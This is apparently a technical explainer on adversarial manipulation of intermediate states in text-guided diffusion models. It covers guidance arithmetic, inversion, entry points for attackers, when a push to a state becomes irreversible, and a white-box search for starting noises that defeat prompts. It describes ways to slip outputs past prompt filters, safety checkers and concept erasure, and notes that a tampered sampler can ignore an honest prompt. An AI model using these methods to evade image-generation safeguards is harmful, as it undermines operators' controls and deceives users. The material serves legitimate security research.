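# Adversarial Manipulation of Intermediate States in Text-Guided Diffusion Models

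## What are a diffusion model's intermediate states, and how does a text prompt guide them?

A text-guided diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 2 or Imagen, is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into an image. Generation starts from an array of random numbers, the starting noise, and proceeds in steps, often between 20 and 100. At each step the network (the denoiser) predicts which part of the array is noise, and a short program (the sampler) removes some of it. The partly denoised image between two steps is an intermediate state, z_t, where t marks the noise level. The starting noise is z_T, the finished result is z_0, and the sequence from z_T to z_0 is the trajectory.

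Many safeguards on these models act on the prompt or the finished image. In *Responsible Diffusion*, a survey of threats and countermeasures, Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) name the two widely used methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged as prompt filters, which screen the text, and safety checkers, which screen the image. Concept erasure instead edits the weights so that the model no longer generates a chosen concept, such as one painter's style, though Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TINA+* that most erasure methods only cut the link between the words and the image. In adversarial manipulation of intermediate states, an attacker leaves the prompt unchanged and alters the starting noise, a state partway along the trajectory or the network's internal activations, so that the image departs from the prompt or gets past a safeguard that relies on it. How far such a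 change can go depends on how the prompt acts at each step.

### Adding noise and taking it away

To make training examples, developers take a real image z_0 and mix it with Gaussian noise ε, meaning independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The coefficient ᾱ_t follows a fixed schedule that falls from 1 at t = 0 to almost 0 at t = T. At ᾱ_t = 0.36, the state is 0.6 times the image plus 0.8 times the noise. The denoiser predicts the noise ε from z_t and t, and training reduces the squared error of that prediction. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, observe that this objective depends only on the distribution of each single state given its image, not on how one state follows another. They could therefore use a faster sampler without retraining the model. But training only covers states that look like a real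 image under the right amount of Gaussian noise, so it gives no assurance about the denoiser's output on a state that someone has altered.

Stable Diffusion applies all this to a compressed version of the image. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) introduced the design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. They reasoned that most of the bits in a digital image record detail that nobody perceives, yet a denoiser that works on pixels still uses computation on it. Training the strongest pixel-space models of the time could take 150 to 1,000 days on a V100 graphics processor, and drawing 50,000 samples from one took about five days on an A100. Rombach and colleagues first train an encoder, which shrinks the image to a smaller grid of numbers called the latent, and a decoder, which turns a latent back into a picture. They tested latents whose sides were shorter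 than the image's by factors from 1 (no shrinking) to 32. Diffusion then operates on latents, and the decoder runs once, at the end. An intermediate state is therefore a grid of numbers with no direct visual meaning until it is decoded, and a safety checker that screens finished pictures runs only after the trajectory ends.

The sampler that Song and colleagues proposed goes by the name of their paper, DDIM. It has become the standard tool for work on states: according to *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* (2023), the vast majority of diffusion-based editing methods use it. A DDIM step has two parts. First the sampler estimates the clean latent from the current state, using the denoiser's prediction e:

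ẑ_0 = (z_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · e) / √ᾱ_t

This is the mixing formula solved for z_0, with the guess e in place of the true noise. An estimate made from heavy noise is rough, so the sampler does not stop there. It puts noise back, at the next lower level s, with the same prediction:

z_s = √ᾱ_s · ẑ_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_s) · e

Take a single number in the latent, with z_t = 1, ᾱ_t = 0.36, ᾱ_s = 0.64 and e = 0.5. The clean estimate is (1 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 = 1, and the next state is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. (The values are invented, and the jump in noise level is larger than a 50-step sampler would make.)

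A DDIM step adds no new noise, so for a given model, prompt and sampler setting, the finished image depends only on the starting noise, z_T. Song and colleagues generated images from the same z_T using different numbers of steps, and found that 20-step images shared most of their high-level features with 1,000-step images but differed in detail. The older DDPM sampler adds new noise at every step, so the same z_T leads to very different images. DDIM's determinism helps anyone who wants to manipulate a generation, because a change at one step has a repeatable effect on everything after it.

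Such a change can also grow. *Test-Time Iterative Error Correction for Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025) derives how an error at one DDIM step passes into the next. Each step multiplies the incoming error by a matrix that combines the sampler's coefficients with the denoiser's sensitivity to its input. The measured norm of this matrix was consistently above 1 across timesteps, which allows exponential growth but does not guarantee that every error grows. The errors in that study came from compressing the network and reusing its cached outputs, not from deliberate changes. A deliberately chosen change is presumably more likely than a rounding error to lie along a direction in which errors grow, but the study did not test this.

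### How the prompt reaches the denoiser

A text encoder first converts the prompt into a table of numbers with one row per token (a word or a piece of one). In the design of Rombach and colleagues, the denoiser takes in this table through cross-attention layers, which compute

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The queries Q come from the denoiser's internal representation of z_t, with one query per position in the latent. The keys K and values V come from the encoded prompt, with one key and one value per token. The product QKᵀ gives a score for each pair of position and token, and dividing by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, keeps the scores in a moderate range. Softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. Each position then receives the weighted average of the value vectors, so a position with a high weight on "cat" receives mostly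 the value vector for "cat".

K and V depend only on the prompt and the weights, so they stay the same at every step. Q changes at each step because z_t changes. The prompt's contribution therefore depends on both the text and the current state, so someone who alters the state also changes the prompt's effect without editing the prompt.

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) shows how strongly these weights affect the picture. The method takes the attention maps (the softmax weights, laid out over the picture) from one generation and injects them into a second generation with an edited prompt, so that the second picture keeps the layout of the first. In one example, injecting only the maps for the word "butterfly" preserved the insect's structure and appearance while its surroundings changed. Without the injection, the same prompt gives drastically different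 images with two different random seeds (the numbers a program uses to generate its starting noise), because the prompt leaves the composition largely open and the intermediate state determines much of it.

### Classifier-free guidance

Conditioning through cross-attention alone gives the text fairly little influence over the image. Mokady, Hertz and colleagues (2023), in *Null-text Inversion for Editing Real Images using Guided Diffusion Models*, list amplifying the text's effect among the key challenges of text-guided generation. The usual method is classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, developed to replace classifier guidance. Classifier guidance trains a separate classifier on noisy images and pushes each state in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence in the wanted label. Ho and Salimans objected to the extra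 network. They also noticed that following a classifier's gradient resembles an adversarial attack on the classifier, which made it hard to tell whether good scores on classifier-based quality measures reflected better images.

Their formula follows from one property of the denoiser: its noise prediction approximates −σ times the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy state, where σ is the current noise level. Suppose one wants states z that are probable in themselves and also recognisable as matching a prompt c. The quantity to raise is p(z) · p(c | z)^w, where the exponent w sets how much the match counts. By Bayes' rule p(c | z) is proportional to p(z | c) / p(z), so no classifier is necessary, and the gradient of the logarithm is

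∇log p(z) + w · [∇log p(z | c) − ∇log p(z)]

Multiplying by −σ turns each gradient into a noise prediction:

e = e_null + w (e_text − e_null)

Here e_text is the prediction with the prompt, and e_null is the prediction at the same state with an empty prompt (null text). The bracketed term is the guidance difference, and w is the guidance scale.

One network supplies both predictions. During training, the developers occasionally replace the caption with an empty string so that the network also learns to denoise without a description, as *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) describes. Ho and Salimans tried this on 10, 20 and 50 per cent of examples. The two lower rates did about equally well, and the highest did worse throughout. During generation, the network has to run twice per step to make both predictions.

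Ho and Salimans write (1 + w) · e_text − w · e_null, so their w is one less than the w used here. Mokady and colleagues write w · e_text + (1 − w) · e_null, which is the formula used here with its terms rearranged.

Ho and Salimans stress that the derivation holds only for exact gradients. A trained network approximates them, and the difference between two of its outputs is not generally the gradient of any classifier. Ho and Salimans carried the formula over from the exact case and justified it by its results. Strong guidance makes each image more typical of its label but the whole collection less varied. On 64 × 64-pixel ImageNet images, with class labels in place of text, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 5 in the present notation increased the Inception score, which is higher when a classifier can label the images confidently, from 53.7 to 260.2. The FID, a measure of distance from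 the real images in which lower is better, improved slightly at a scale of 1.1 but rose overall from 1.8 to 26.2.

Now one number by hand. Let e_null = 0.2 and e_text = 0.5 for some entry of the latent, and let w = 7.5, which Mokady and colleagues give as the default for Stable Diffusion. The guided prediction is

0.2 + 7.5 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.45

That is almost five times the prediction the network made with the prompt. In the DDIM step worked out earlier, e_null alone would give a next state of 1.24, e_text alone 1.10, and the guided prediction 0.19. The prompt alone therefore lowers the next state by 0.14, and guidance increases that shift to 1.05.

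A guided step therefore amplifies small errors in either prediction. An error of 0.01 in e_text moves the result by 0.075, and the same error in e_null moves it by 0.065 in the opposite direction. The effect of e_null is easy to overlook because e_null is computed without the user's prompt.

The formula returns e_text unchanged when w = 1 and e_null when w = 0. In the second case the model "fully disregards the guidance signal", as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) puts it for its own version of the parameter. The text also has no effect if the prompt is itself null text. Then e_text and e_null are the same prediction at the same state, so the bracket is zero and e = 0.2 + 7.5 × 0 = 0.2. No guidance scale changes this result. If a generation on null text produces a recognisable object, such as a car, text guidance cannot be the explanation, which leaves the weights and the states.

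### Negative prompts

Many image generators let users name things they do not want. The software puts this negative prompt where null text would otherwise go:

e = e_neg + w (e_text − e_neg)

Each step now moves away from the prediction for the unwanted content. If e_neg = 0.4 in the example, the guided value drops from 2.45 to 0.4 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.15, even though the prompt and state are unchanged. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) describes the operation as a linear recombination of two conditional predictions, so it is misleading to think of it as deleting words.

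A negative prompt also does not guarantee that a concept stays out of the picture. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts* that a negative prompt takes effect only after the positive prompt has rendered the content in question. The two then cancel each other in the latent, which removes the content, so the method depends on what is already in the state. Ban and colleagues also documented an inducing effect, in which the negative prompt guides more strongly towards the unwanted concept than the positive prompt does, and the concept appears in the picture. They also found that noise predictions at successive steps are highly correlated, so a trajectory tends to continue once it is under way. Semantic guidance, which adds or suppresses named concepts through extra terms of the same general kind, also depends on what is already in the state.

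### Inversion

Sampling runs from noise to image. Inversion goes the other way and traces a given image back to a starting noise from which the model reproduces it. Editors use it to alter a real photograph while keeping its composition. Solving the DDIM step for the noisier state gives

z_t = √(ᾱ_t / ᾱ_s) · z_s + [√(1 − ᾱ_t) − √(ᾱ_t (1 − ᾱ_s) / ᾱ_s)] · e(z_t)

where e(z_t) is the denoiser's prediction at z_t. The unknown z_t stands on both sides. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *An Iteration-Free Fixed-Point Estimator for Diffusion Inversion*, explain the usual way round this: standard DDIM inversion uses the prediction at the neighbouring state z_s, which is already known, and assumes that predictions hardly differ between adjacent steps. In the running example the way back from 1.1 is 0.75 × 1.1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 1, which is exactly right. But that takes the prediction at z_t, and suppose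 the denoiser's output at z_s is 0.6. The result is then 1.035. The next backward step starts from the wrong place and adds an error of its own.

Smaller steps reduce the reconstruction error because neighbouring states are then more alike. Song and colleagues encoded and reconstructed the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, with a model that takes no prompt. The mean squared error, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 500. *Timestep Rescheduling in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) also attributes the error to following a continuous path in finite steps, and proposes choosing the step sizes to reduce it.

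Mokady and colleagues report that the error accumulated during DDIM inversion is negligible for unconditional models, but that a large guidance scale amplifies it. The reconstruction then shows visible artefacts, and the recovered noise may no longer look Gaussian, which makes it a poor starting point for edits. Xiang and colleagues report that the caption helps a text-to-image model reconstruct faithfully, and that inversion on null text makes the small errors worse. The two claims concern different things, although they appear to conflict. Mokady and colleagues compare generation with and without strong guidance, while Xiang and colleagues withhold the caption from a model that normally relies on one. Both groups agree that plain DDIM inversion is unreliable for the models people use in practice.

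One repair is to use a fixed-point method, which starts with a guess for z_t, computes the prediction there, uses it to obtain a better z_t, and repeats. This takes several runs of the network per step, and Chen and colleagues note that the quality oscillates as the repetitions increase. Their own estimator needs only one run because it uses the image being inverted, which is already known. It compares the denoiser's clean estimate at the previous step with the true latent and assumes that the error will be about the same at the current step. EDICT, which *An Edit Friendly DDPM Noise Space* summarises, achieves mathematically exact inversion by carrying two coupled noise vectors that invert each other in turn.

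Mokady and colleagues correct the forward pass instead. They invert the image at w = 1 and record the trajectory. Then they generate at w = 7.5, adjusting the embedding of the null text at every step until the state returns to the recorded trajectory. The prompt and weights stay fixed, and the reconstruction is nearly perfect. They intended the method for image editing, but it also clearly shows that someone can determine what a model draws by changing only the part of the guidance formula that doesn't use the prompt.

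### Four points of entry and the access they need

A generation can thus change at four places while the prompt stays the same.

| Point of entry | What changes | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | z_T | Anyone who runs the open weights or tampers with the software. The supplier of an input image, indirectly, if the editing tool inverts it. A user of a hosted service, if the service accepts a seed |
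| State between steps | z_t partway along the trajectory | Anyone who runs the open weights or tampers with the software. The supplier of an input image, indirectly, if editing starts from a partly noised copy |
| Activations | Values inside the denoiser, such as attention maps | Anyone who runs the open weights or tampers with the software |
| Guidance term | e_null, the guidance scale, or an added term | Anyone who runs the open weights or tampers with the software. A user of a hosted service, in part, if it offers a negative prompt or a guidance setting |

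Security research usually sorts an attacker's access into three levels. As Wei and colleagues define them, a black-box attacker sees only the finished images, a grey-box attacker also extracts the denoiser's intermediate output at each timestep, and a white-box attacker has the parameters, architecture and code. These levels don't distinguish extracting a state from writing an altered one back into the sampler, and the grey-box definition mentions only extraction. An attack that writes altered states back needs control of the sampling loop, however it is classified.

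Users of a hosted service have the least control over the intermediate states. A seed selects one of many possible starting noises but does not let the user design one, so a user cannot supply a noise obtained by inversion if the service accepts only seeds. A negative prompt or guidance slider gives the user some control over the guidance term, within the operator's limits.

People who supply input images have a narrower but more interesting way to manipulate the states, because they need not run the model themselves. *DIA* (2025) describes the two common ways editing tools take in a picture. SDEdit, one of the first such methods, adds noise up to a chosen level and denoises from there under the text. Other tools invert the picture. Either way, the encoded picture becomes part of a state. At ᾱ_t = 0.36, it still has a weight of 0.6. A photographer who alters a file before publishing it therefore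 alters the state from which a stranger's edit will start.

People who run open weights on their own machines can change all four. They can also delete the prompt filter and the safety checker, so manipulating a state gains them little against those safeguards. Manipulation matters more when the safeguard is in the weights, as with concept erasure, where it tests what the weights can still produce. Xiang and colleagues use it this way when they search for starting noises under null text.

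Someone who tampers with the software has the same technical capabilities, but the victim is the user. The user enters an honest prompt and the altered sampler or model doesn't follow it as intended. Checking the prompt doesn't reveal the tampering. The most similar established threat in the survey by Wei and colleagues is a backdoored third-party model that a developer downloads and builds on without knowing about the backdoor.

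## What happens when a change to the state opposes the text guidance?

Suppose someone is generating a picture of a cat and, partway through, replaces the intermediate state with one that resembles a noisy car, without changing the prompt. At the next step, the denoiser makes both of its predictions from the altered state, so the guidance difference changes too. The sampler keeps no record of the original trajectory. Whether the final image shows a cat depends on how much the two predictions differ at the altered state and how much noise the sampler still has to remove.

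### How a push shrinks or grows

The arithmetic is simpler after dividing each state by √ᾱ_t. The result, x, is the clean latent plus noise of variance s = (1 − ᾱ_t) / ᾱ_t, which is very large at the start and 0 at the end. The DDIM step from variance s to a lower variance s′ becomes

x′ = D(x) + r · (x − D(x)), with r = √(s′ / s)

where D(x) is the estimate of the clean latent. Each step moves the state part of the way towards the estimate. Now add a small push δ to x. To a first approximation, the next state changes by

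[r + (1 − r) · D′(x)] · δ

The slope D′(x) measures how much the estimate moves when the state moves. If the slope is 0, the push doesn't change the estimate, and the push shrinks by the factor r at every step until it is gone at the end. If the slope is 1, the push stays unchanged, and if the slope is above 1, the push grows. In a real latent the slope is a matrix, so a push can grow in one direction and shrink in another. The matrix norms above 1 in the previous section describe the worst direction.

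Guidance also changes the slope, which is how much the result changes per unit of push. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, solved a case in which guidance strongly damps pushes. Their data are single numbers with mean 0 and a variance of 2 overall and 1 under the condition. With guidance weight w, guided DDIM turns starting noise of variance 1 into finished values of variance 2^(1 − w). The map is linear here, so a push of 1 on the starting noise changes the result by the square root of that variance, which is 1 at w = 1 but only about 0.1 at w = 7.5.

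The DDIM and DDPM samplers produce the same distribution without guidance, but with w = 7.5, the formulas of Bradley and Nakkiran give a variance of 0.011 for DDIM and 0.14 for DDPM, so a robustness result from one sampler does not carry over to the other. They also proved that, for very small steps, guided DDPM is equivalent to alternating an ordinary DDIM step under the prompt with a step of Langevin dynamics. The Langevin step moves the state towards higher probability under a sharpened version of the prompt's distribution and adds a little fresh noise. This step opposes a push, but it follows a local gradient, and Bradley and Nakkiran note that Langevin dynamics on its own is impractically slow for many distributions. If a push has put the state among the cars, and a wide stretch of improbable states separates cars from cats, these small steps may never carry it back.

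### A one-dimensional example

The following is an illustration with exact formulas, not a measurement on a trained model. Let the clean value be +1 (a cat) or −1 (a car), equally likely without text. The text makes +1 90 per cent likely. The state x is the clean value plus noise of variance s. By Bayes' rule, the best clean estimates are

tanh(x / s) without text, and tanh(x / s + 0.5 ln 9) with it.

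CFG combines clean estimates exactly as it combines noise predictions, because the weights in its formula add to 1. Suppose we force the state to x = −1 at three noise levels and apply guidance with w = 7.5.

| Noise variance s | Estimate without text | Estimate with text | Difference | Guided estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.762 | 0.098 | 0.860 | 5.69 |
| 0.5 | −0.964 | −0.717 | 0.247 | 0.89 |
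| 0.25 | −0.9993 | −0.9940 | 0.0053 | −0.96 |

The pattern follows from the odds of +1 against −1. At x = −1, the state alone puts these odds at e^(−2/s), and the text multiplies them by 9 at every noise level. At s = 1 the product is 0.135 × 9 = 1.22, which slightly favours +1. At s = 0.25 it is 0.00034 × 9 = 0.003, which strongly favours −1. The text's fixed factor of 9 can't offset the state at low noise because the state's odds against +1 grow exponentially as s falls.

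Taking further DDIM steps at s = 0.25 and s = 0.0625, and then finishing, shows where these states end up. After the push at s = 0.5, the state moves from −1 to −0.45. The guided estimate there is 1.67, larger than before, because the text has more influence on a state nearer the middle. The next step brings the state to 0.61, and the last brings it to +1. After the push at s = 0.25, the state moves only to −0.98 and finishes at −1. The text therefore corrects the early push but not the late one. The guidance scale would have to be about 187 to raise the guided estimate at s = 0.25 to just 0.

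Much of the correction here comes from guidance. At w = 1, even the push at s = 1 ends at −1, because an estimate of 0.098 is too weak to pull the state back.

How late a push can succeed depends on how firmly the text rules out the alternative, as well as on the noise schedule. Suppose the text makes +1 certain instead of 90 per cent likely. The estimate with text is then +1 at every state, and at s = 0.25 the guided estimate is −0.9993 + 7.5 × 1.9993, or about 14. The next step moves the state to 6.5, far beyond any value in the data, and the step after that brings it to +1, so the late push fails.

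The number of entries in the latent also matters. If four entries share the same sign and someone forces them all to −1, their evidence adds up, and the estimates at s = 1 equal those for a single entry at s = 0.25. A real latent has thousands of entries, so a push that changes many of them consistently can become irreversible while the state still looks like heavy noise. A push on one small patch provides much less evidence.

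The example doesn't show how a trained denoiser behaves at an altered state. For the null-text prediction, such a state is fairly similar to the training data, since null text covers all training images, including cars. But hardly any training pair combines the text "cat" with an almost finished car, so the network has to extrapolate for that prediction, and guidance multiplies its error by 7.5. It might behave like the 90 per cent text, the certain text, or neither. Finding out requires altering states in a real model and looking at the pictures.

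### When the content of an image becomes fixed

Several studies have measured something close to this without an attacker. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) add noise to a finished image, denoise it and check which features have survived. They prove results for data that fall into separate clusters. For example, with enough added noise, images of brown cats become indistinguishable from those of other cats, and with more noise still, cats begin to overlap with everything else. In the window between those two noise levels, the procedure turns a picture of a brown cat into one of a random cat. For Gaussian clusters of equal spread, the two levels depend mainly on the logarithms of the largest distance from brown cats to any other cats and the smallest distance from cats to non-cats. When clusters are nested, there is a sequence of such windows, and a sampler passes through them from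 coarse features to fine ones.

Li and Chen tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 250 pictures of cars and a 500-step DDPM sampler, and labelled the results with CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image. Agreement on the background fell by 25 per cent as the added noise rose from step 480 to 490, and agreement on the car's size fell by 15 per cent between steps 470 and 490. Agreement on colour fell less sharply, between steps 450 and 470. Sampling runs from step 500 down to 0, so background and size become fixed before colour, and all three are fixed within about the first tenth of the steps. The test is small and its labels are coarse. The prompt also asked for a brightly coloured car against a black and white background, so some of the agreement may come from the text rather than the state.

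Random noise is also a weak attack. The experiment shows when noise of a given strength stops changing a feature, but someone who can write to the state can do more than add noise. After a window has closed, small changes have little effect because the sampler pulls the state back toward the cluster it is in. For the same reason, if someone moves the state all the way into another cluster, it tends to stay there, as happened at s = 0.25 in the example.

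*Blink of an eye* (2025) derives a simpler version of the theory. For two Gaussian clusters centred at μ and −μ, the window lies around time ln ‖μ‖ in the noising process, and its width does not depend on the number of dimensions. This agrees with the four-entry calculation above, because four entries double the length of μ, which quadruples the noise variance at which the outcome becomes fixed.

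The meaning of a window depends on the sampler. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) compares two ways of sampling from a distribution with two modes. Under deterministic sampling, the starting noise determines which mode comes out. Under a "memoryless" sampler, which adds enough noise along the way to make the result independent of the start, both modes remain possible until a short window in the middle. With DDIM, which is deterministic, the window is the period in which a small interference can still switch the result that the starting noise would otherwise produce. In the one-dimensional example without text, the slope of the clean estimate at x = 0, the border between the outcomes, is 1/s, so any push there grows from s = 1 downwards. At x = −1 and s = 0.25, the slope is about 0.005 and small pushes die away.

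Guidance itself can make a mistake permanent. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) visualises the trajectory of a generation whose prompt asked for four cups, at a constant guidance scale of 9. Strong early guidance sharpened an ambiguous dark region into the beginnings of a fifth cup, and later steps refined that cup. Under a schedule with weaker early guidance, the region stayed diffuse and then disappeared. One example does not show how often this happens, but nobody tampered with this trajectory, and full text guidance still failed to remove an object that contradicted the text.

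### Schedules that change the guidance scale

The cup example suggests using less guidance early on. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues had already tested this on a large scale in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024). They also used a one-dimensional example with exact denoisers and a condition that allows two outcomes. With w = 6 at every noise level, guidance drove the trajectories outside the data early on and lost one outcome almost entirely. Turning guidance off at high noise recovered the lost outcome, while turning it off at low noise changed little.

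The image experiments kept the guidance weight w constant inside a middle interval and set it to 1 elsewhere. On 512 × 512-pixel ImageNet images, the largest network's best FID came from guiding 6 of 32 steps at w = 2.0, which improved it from 1.81 to 1.40. A smaller network of the same family improved from 2.23 to 1.68. Tests that switched guidance on or off at one step at a time consistently underestimated the harm from guidance, which suggests that the harm builds up over consecutive steps. Measuring the effect of a change to the state at a single step would probably underestimate it too.

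Cai, Su and Wang (2026), in *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance*, give a geometric reason why guidance does harm early in sampling. At high noise, both clean estimates are close to averages over the data, so guided trajectories head for an extrapolated average: the overall mean plus w times the distance from it to the mean under the prompt. In the one-dimensional example, this point is 0 + 7.5 × 0.8 = 6, whatever the starting noise. This pull cancels early pushes well, but it also cancels the variety that users want. Limiting guidance to an interval of noise levels gives up some of the resistance to early pushes to regain variety. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did not alter any states, so the size of this loss is unknown, but an operator who adopts such a schedule for its better FID should not assume that resistance to early pushes stays the same.

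Cai and colleagues prove that, late in the trajectory, the guidance difference fades near the data that the prompt describes. With t running from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished), their upper bound on the difference shrinks like exp(−C / (1 − t)²) / (1 − t). Trajectories that come close enough to a well-separated cluster stay close to it. They tested this in practice on 256 × 256-pixel ImageNet images with w = 2 and 20 steps, dropping guidance partway and finishing with the unconditional prediction alone.

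| Guidance dropped after | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Step 6 | 8.45 |
| Step 12 | 6.24 |
| Step 16 | 6.23 |
| Never | 6.24 |

From step 12 onwards, the state carries enough information about the class for the network to finish the image without being given the class. This also matters when an erased model completes a half-finished image. Text can still influence the image late in a trajectory, however. The experiment used undisturbed trajectories, and the bound holds near the right cluster. If the condition strictly excludes all other data, as the theory assumes and as in the version of the example where +1 is certain, the two predictions differ widely near a wrong cluster and the text keeps moving the state away from it. FID also compares whole collections of images, so it could miss a small share that changed class.

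All these schedules fix the scale in advance. Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, call this open-loop control and propose a scale that depends on the state. They assume that a trained model's distribution under a prompt is a mixture: a share π of the true conditional distribution, and for the rest the unconditional one. Subtracting the unconditional part leads to the usual guidance formula with the scale

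λ = q / (q − (1 − π)), where q = p(c | x) / p(c)

The ratio q is the probability of the prompt c given the current state, divided by its prior probability. With π set to 0.85 for Stable Diffusion 2, the scale is 1.2 at q = 1, 2 at q = 0.3 and 4 at q = 0.2. The scale is capped because it grows without limit as q falls to 0.15.

Strengthening guidance as the state strays from the prompt can fail to undo a late push, although it seems a natural defence. In the one-dimensional example, with the 90 per cent text and the state at −1, q falls from 0.39 at s = 1 to 0.20 at s = 0.25, so the scale rises from 1.6 to 4.0. But the difference it multiplies has by then shrunk to 0.0053, and the late push survives. This is arguably correct, because −1 has a one-in-ten chance under that text. If the text makes +1 certain, q drops to almost 0 at s = 0.25 and the scale reaches its cap.

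A real model does not supply q directly, so Koulischer and colleagues estimate it with a running tally. After each step, the tally is updated by comparing how well the predictions with and without the prompt account for the state that the sampler reached. The tally is biased toward the prompt because the prediction with the prompt largely produced that state, so they subtract an offset. If someone alters the state after the tally has been updated, the tally never includes that change, and only the steps that follow can reveal the conflict. This follows from the algorithm's design, but the study does not test it.

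On ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels with a deterministic sampler, the method reached an FID of 2.50, compared with 2.97 for CFG and 2.31 for limited-interval guidance. On Stable Diffusion 2, the average guidance scale rose with prompt difficulty across 60 prompts, and trajectories already close to the prompt received less guidance than those far from it. Koulischer and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the mixture assumption for its simplicity, tested only a small ImageNet model and did not evaluate text-to-image quality quantitatively.

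*TrajCFG* (2026) sets a separate guidance scale for each position in a video model's latent, lower where the direction of recent steps has been consistent and higher where it keeps changing. This rule is based on tests on 90 videos, in which the error tended to fall with less guidance at consistent positions and with more guidance at the others. A change to the state that opposes the text guidance would presumably alter the direction of the steps and so raise the scale. But every state in the tests was made by adding noise to a real video, so none contradicted its prompt.

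### Starting noises that defeat ordinary prompts

Changing the starting noise can defeat the text guidance, even though this is the earliest state and, in the one-dimensional example, early changes are the easiest to correct. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) reports starting noises from which the model fails to produce a common object when the prompt plainly asks for a photo of it. The paper's method, SAGE, needs white-box access. It keeps the prompt and weights fixed and searches for a change to random starting noise that lowers the score a group of image classifiers gives the object.

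The search is difficult because gradients fade as they pass back through the many denoising steps, so Liu and colleagues added a temporary shortcut from the starting noise to a later state and removed it before generating the final image. The search can also fool the classifiers instead of the generator. To reduce this risk, they combined several classifiers, including one trained only on object outlines, and had three people check the results.

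Each experiment ran 512 times, over 20 object categories. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the classifiers counted every search as a success and the human annotators confirmed 80.7 per cent. The confirmed rates were 74.6 per cent on DeepFloyd and 88.9 per cent on GLIDE, two other text-to-image models. Some failures were distorted images. Others looked natural but showed only a background typical of the object, without the object itself.

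The search could produce noise that no user would ever draw, so Liu and colleagues tested whether the values in each starting noise could have come from a standard Gaussian. They classed 12.7 per cent of the noises found on Stable Diffusion 2.1 as outliers. The baseline, a standard gradient attack, produced 75.0 per cent outliers and had a confirmed success rate of only 12.5 per cent, but this comparison is weak because the baseline has the gradient problem that SAGE was designed to avoid. The outlier test is also lenient because it checks the distribution of the values but not their arrangement, so it could pass a noise with a faint pattern. And the changes were not tiny, since the search could move each entry by up to 1, a full standard deviation of the noise.

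Random sampling provides the better evidence that such noises occur naturally. Liu and colleagues generated images from ordinary random noise for five categories that SAGE had identified as fragile, then counted the images unrelated to the prompt. The rate was 2.7 per cent for Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2 per cent for version 1.5 and 50.5 per cent for GLIDE. They also report that the failures found by the search lie in connected regions, where neighbouring noises fail in the same way.

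This result may differ from the example because the example's push has a fixed size, whereas SAGE adjusts thousands of entries based on the outcome of the whole guided process. It may also differ because a network's estimates, unlike the example's, are inexact. The background-only images also suggest that the text rules out less than its wording implies, perhaps because captions often name things that are barely visible in the photograph. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to a mismatch between the space of prompts and the space of starting noises.

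The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current systems. Later work makes use of the same sensitivity to starting noise. Koulischer and colleagues describe newer methods that generate a limited number of trajectories, score them with a reward model and continue only the most promising ones. This selection would help little if every starting noise led to an image that matched the prompt equally well.

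### Flow matching and distilled guidance

Many large image and video generators now use flow matching. Training mixes image and noise along a straight line, z_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · z_0, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished image). The network predicts the velocity z_0 − ε. With exact predictions, the velocity at a state z is (D − z) / (1 − t), where D is again the estimate of the clean latent, so each step still moves the state towards that estimate. CFG combines two velocities with the same formula as before.

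The one-dimensional example therefore still applies if the noise variance s is written as ((1 − t) / t)², which puts the three pushes at t = 0.50, 0.59 and 0.67. Cai and colleagues also show that changing the time schedule in training does not change the ideal trajectory, only how fast the sampler moves along it. Two models can thus have the same window at quite different step numbers, so comparisons between them should use noise levels. The usual flow-matching samplers are deterministic, like DDIM.

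Guidance distillation changes more, because developers train a student network to output the guided prediction directly, often with the guidance scale as an additional input. This avoids CFG's second run of the network at each step. Generation then uses a single prediction, so a negative prompt has no place in the formula. An attacker also has no separate e_null to replace, which closes one of the entry points described earlier, but can still change the starting noise, the states and the activations.

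A student will correct a push exactly as its teacher does if it gives the same guided prediction at every state, but its training is unlikely to have included states such as an almost finished car under the prompt "cat". The teacher at least has a well-founded null-text prediction at such a state, while the student has to extrapolate the whole guided result, including the large values that strong corrections require. If developers also train the student to work in very few steps, each push leaves fewer later steps in which the text could undo it. Feedback Guidance cannot run on such a student in its usual form, because it compares two predictions and the student makes only one. To find out how far the text and the state disagree, an operator has to run the original two-prediction model alongside the student or judge from the finished pictures.

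## How does semantic guidance steer a generation, and how well does it resist opposing pressure?

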